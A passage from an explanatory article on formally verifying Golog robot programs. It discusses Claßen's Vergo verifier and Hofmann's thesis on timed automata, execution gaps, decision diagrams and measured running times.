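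The formula may not express what the customers want. The liveness property requires the robot to select every request, so a program that selected each one and then did nothing about it would also satisfy the formula. Published examples have the same problem. In Claßen's 2018 experiments, one test question for the dish robot is whether cup1 in room1 will eventually be cleaned, written as AF¬Dirty(cup1, room1). No dish is dirty at the start, and "eventually" includes the present moment, so the formula is true before the robot does anything. This doesn't affect the experiments, which measure running times. The formula that matches the question is AG(Dirty(cup1, room1) ⊃ AF¬Dirty(cup1, room1)), and it is false because new dishes can keep arriving without the robot ever acting.

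The guarantee holds on the robot only if every action finishes and is as indivisible as the theory assumes. If a cleaning trolley blocks the corridor, bringCoffee(Sue) never ends, and the proof doesn't cover this case because no run in the model corresponds to it. Properties are also evaluated only before and after each action, so "the robot is never in the server room" can be true in the model even if the way to Sue's desk leads through the server room. In the model, nothing can happen between a test and the action that follows it, whereas a real interpreter needs some time to evaluate the test and send the command.

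The low-level software has to do what the name of the action suggests. The verifier treats bringCoffee(Sue) only as a term, but the navigation software has to find Sue. If Sue and Bill have swapped desks and nobody has updated the map, the log contains bringCoffee(Sue) and Bill gets the coffee. If Bill never asked for coffee, the robot has violated the safety property even though the log satisfies it.

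Finally, the robot's interpreter has to run the program by the same rules the verifier used. Many Golog interpreters rely on Prolog, which treats whatever it can't prove as false. Suppose the dish robot enters a room and its theory leaves open whether any dishes there are dirty. In the verified semantics, the test "some dish here is dirty" is true if the room actually has a dirty dish. A Prolog interpreter can't prove that a dish is dirty, so it ends the loop and leaves, even if one is. Claßen says his system, *Vergo*, passes all inference to a theorem prover to avoid mixing Prolog evaluation with logical reasoning in this way.

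### Two robots with the same actions

Till Hofmann's thesis, *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, is about the assumption that low-level software can take care of everything below the level of named actions. It compares two robots. Caesar, a household robot, can reach far onto a table, but it has to line up carefully first because it has conventional wheels. The other robot, which carries workpieces between machines in the RoboCup Logistics League, can drive in any direction but has to come close to a machine to grasp something. Both can drive, pick up and put down, so a Golog theory would describe them the same way.

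Robots usually have a layered architecture in which the Golog program sends one command at a time to a separate layer of software, which carries it out. This works badly when a low-level step has to start before the command that needs it. The logistics robot's camera needs several seconds to start, and it shouldn't run all the time because it can interfere with the machines' light barriers. If the lower layer starts the camera only when the grasp command arrives, the robot has to wait. Caesar's arm moves while it calibrates, so it must calibrate away from obstacles, before the robot reaches the table. Hofmann also points out that proofs cannot cover details hidden in the lower layer, so they cannot show, for example, that the robot never holds a heavy object for more than ten seconds.

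His remedy leaves the abstract program as it is and adds the missing steps automatically. He models each component as a timed automaton. The camera's automaton has three states, off, booting and on, and booting takes between four and six seconds. Formulas of metric temporal logic then connect the components with the program's actions. This one describes behaviour to avoid:

    F( ¬CamOn ∧ Grasping )  ∨  F( ¬CamOn ∧ F≤1 Grasping )

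It is true if the camera is off while the robot is grasping, or at any moment in the second before.

### Adding the missing steps

Hofmann treats the task as synthesis against the environment. The robot controls when each action starts, and the environment controls when it ends. An algorithm looks for a controller that runs the program and avoids the forbidden behaviour however long the actions take. For a program in which the robot drives to a machine and grasps an object, the controller starts the drive, boots the camera either on the way or after arrival, waits until the camera has run long enough, and then starts the grasp. The controller has a separate branch for each relevant way the durations can turn out.

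The computation took 3 seconds when the camera had to run for one second before the grasp, and 100 seconds when it had to run for ten. When the program could switch the camera on and off repeatedly, the computation took 42 seconds for a two-second requirement and 2,849 seconds, or about 47 minutes, for a three-second one. It did not finish in a reasonable time for longer requirements. In a household scenario, the robot had to align itself with a table before grasping a cup, with no limit on how long an action could take. Computing a controller took between 10 and 334 seconds.

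Hofmann proves that this kind of synthesis, and the verification of timing properties on all terminating executions, are decidable for finitely many objects. Synthesis is undecidable over infinite executions, so the method doesn't cover the coffee robot's endless loop. One could apply it to a single round of selecting, picking up and delivering, but would then have to show separately that each round leaves the camera and the arm in a state where the next round can start. Hofmann suggests using a restricted logic, Safety MTL, to extend the method to endless programs.

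His other method is faster because it solves a simpler problem. It takes a fixed sequence of actions and assumes that the robot also controls how long each one takes. It combines the sequence, the component models and the constraints into one timed automaton, and the model checker UPPAAL searches this automaton for a path to the end. In the thesis's example, a drive takes 30 to 45 seconds, the camera may come on only in the last four seconds of the drive, and the grasp must start on arrival with the camera running. The computed schedule is:

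| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | the drive starts |
| 26 | the camera starts booting |
| 30 | the drive ends, the camera is ready, and the grasp starts |
| 45 | the grasp ends |

The schedule fails if the drive takes 45 seconds, because the camera then comes on 19 seconds before arrival. No controller could guarantee these constraints if the environment decided when the drive ends, because booting takes at least four seconds and would have to start exactly four seconds before an arrival that the robot can't predict. A schedule found this way shows only that the constraints can be met. If an action takes longer than planned, the robot needs a new schedule.

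For a plan of 50 actions, the computation took half a second with a model of the camera and 42 seconds with models of the camera, the gripper and the communication with four machines. The search in UPPAAL took 9 of those 42 seconds, and building and loading the automaton took most of the rest. For a plan of 300 actions with models of the camera and the gripper, the computation took 53 seconds.

### Hiding noise below the program

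Hofmann's thesis handles unreliable actions and sensors by using two theories of the same robot, a detailed one that includes the noise and an abstract one that omits it. A mapping translates each abstract fact into a formula of the detailed theory and each abstract action into a program. In the example, a robot stands in front of a wall. The abstract theory distinguishes only whether the robot is near, in the middle or far away, and its action goto(far) always works. In the detailed theory, a move can leave the robot where it was without the robot noticing, so goto(far) becomes a program that moves and senses until the robot is certain of its distance.

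Hofmann defines a bisimulation between the two theories. Matched states must agree on all translated facts, and an abstract action must be possible exactly when the program that implements it can run. He proves that if such bisimulations exist for all models of both theories, the theories entail the same formulas up to translation. A programmer can then write and analyse the abstract program without probabilities.

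The theorem's formulas can express what holds after a program, including what the robot believes, but they have no temporal operators for what holds while it runs, so the theorem doesn't carry the coffee robot's liveness property over to the detailed theory. A statement about what holds after a program also doesn't apply if the program never finishes, which happens here if every move leaves the robot in place. People also have to construct the mapping and the matching by hand.

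### Decision diagrams for first-order labels

Even a verifier that ignores cameras and noise has to handle very large formulas. Regression lengthens a formula at every step, so the labels of the graph method can grow exponentially. Claßen's first implementation couldn't verify even the smallest version of the coffee robot. It had enough memory, but once the labels reached a certain size, the theorem prover could not finish an equivalence test within, say, a day. Two other provers had the same problem.

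His solution adapts ordered binary decision diagrams, which have greatly increased the size of the systems that ordinary model checkers can handle. A diagram represents a propositional formula as a sequence of yes/no tests in a fixed order. The diagram for A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A) tests A first and gives 1 if A is true. Otherwise it tests B and gives 1 if B is true and 0 if B is false. The formula A ∨ B has the same diagram. For a fixed order of tests, equivalent propositional formulas always have the same reduced diagram, so redundant conditions such as ¬A disappear. Parts that several diagrams share need to be stored only once.

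Labels contain quantifiers, so they need some preparation. Here is one of Claßen's examples, reworded for dishes:

    ∃x( Dirty(x) ∨ ∀y( Dirty(x) ∧ Cup(x) ∧ ¬Dirty(y) ) )

1. Rewrite rules push each quantifier inwards as far as it will go. "Some x has P or Q" becomes "some x has P, or some x has Q", and anything that doesn't mention x moves out of the scope of ∃x. The result is

       ∃x Dirty(x) ∨ ( ∃x( Dirty(x) ∧ Cup(x) ) ∧ ∀y ¬Dirty(y) )

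2. Each quantified part now counts as a single proposition. If A is "something is dirty" and B is "some cup is dirty", then the last part is ¬A, and the formula is A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A).
3. The diagram reduces this to A ∨ B.
4. The theorem prover checks whether one part implies another. A dirty cup is a dirty thing, so B implies A, and only A remains: something is dirty.

Another rule uses equations to remove quantifiers, so that ∃x(x = d₁ ∧ Dirty(x)) becomes Dirty(d₁). This is useful because regression produces many such equations when it compares the arguments of actions.

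The theorem prover still has to decide whether the labels have settled, but the diagrams give it much shorter formulas. The prover is needed because two equivalent first-order labels can have different diagrams, since a diagram treats each quantified part as a unit.

### Running times

Claßen measured the system on a laptop processor with a limit of 300 seconds per task. These are the times in seconds for three questions about the coffee robot:

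| Places in the queue | Can the queue be empty after the first action? | Can it stay empty until the robot has coffee? | Can the robot go on forever without selecting anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | over 300 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.2 | over 300 |

The answers are yes, no and yes. The last question is difficult because of the formulas, and the number of iterations matters much less. For a queue with k places, the labels settle after k + 2 iterations, so going from one place to three adds only two iterations, but the time grows by a factor of more than 160. Each extra place adds another "some person" quantifier to the labels, and Claßen observed that nested quantifiers slow the provers down considerably.

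The dish robot picks from finite lists of rooms and dishes:

| Rooms | Dishes | Building the graph | Slowest of four questions about cup1 | Will there eventually be a dirty dish somewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 163 | 1.1 | over 300 |

The graph becomes a problem here because, with finite lists, every room and dish gets its own edges, more than a thousand in total for ten rooms and ten dishes. The coffee robot's graph always took 0.065 seconds to build, because a single edge with a variable covers all customers.

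Claßen considers these examples roughly representative of the tasks that Caesar could perform. The comparison applies only to the abstract program. The dish robot's theory leaves out the robot's location and does not include an arm that needs calibrating.

### Implemented decision procedures

Claßen's *Vergo* implements a decision procedure for programs with named objects over local-effect or acyclic theories. It can build the finite system from the two-variable method and check CTL properties on it. For the consistency tests, the user can replace the general theorem prover with a solver for two-variable logic, which always gives an answer. *Vergo* can also pass the finite system to the model checker NuSMV, but according to its documentation, this brings no real gain in speed because *Vergo* must first enumerate all the states. *Vergo* has no verification example for acyclic theories that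 are not local-effect, and Claßen describes the algorithms as proofs of concept.

In the 2018 experiments, this guaranteed method was far slower than the graph method. With five rooms and five dishes, the dish robot's actions can change 30 facts: 25 about dirty dishes and 5 about dishes on the robot. The construction in the decidability proof therefore has to consider 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, sets of effects. The graph method took about 11 seconds to build its graph and answer all five questions, because it computes only what is needed to check the property. However, it used a general theorem prover, so it could still run forever on a problem that is decidable in theory.

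The worst-case bounds for the decidable classes are therefore a poor guide to how long a particular program will take to verify. Engineering also makes a large difference. Hofmann notes that UPPAAL handles large instances of its reachability problem after years of optimization, even though that problem is among the hardest that can be solved with polynomial memory. His own synthesis tool solves a problem with far worse complexity and lacks most of these optimizations.

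Much less of this work has been done on verifiers for Golog. In 2018, Claßen could name only two other implemented systems. One, for game structures, requires complete knowledge of the state and doesn't detect by itself when it has reached a fixpoint. The other, by Li and Liu, handles only terminating programs. Claßen described the work on bounded theories as theoretical, so his measurements for the coffee robot come from the graph method, which isn't guaranteed to stop, even though the robot's theory is bounded.

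*Vergo* also has no connection to a robot's sensors or motors. Another program can pass it the executed actions and sensor results, then request the next action. Whoever writes that program decides what counts as an executed action. If the program reports pickupCoffee as soon as the gripper closes, HoldingCoffee becomes true in the theory even if the gripper missed the cup. If it waits until a sensor confirms the cup, a missed grasp leaves HoldingCoffee false, and the robot can try again.
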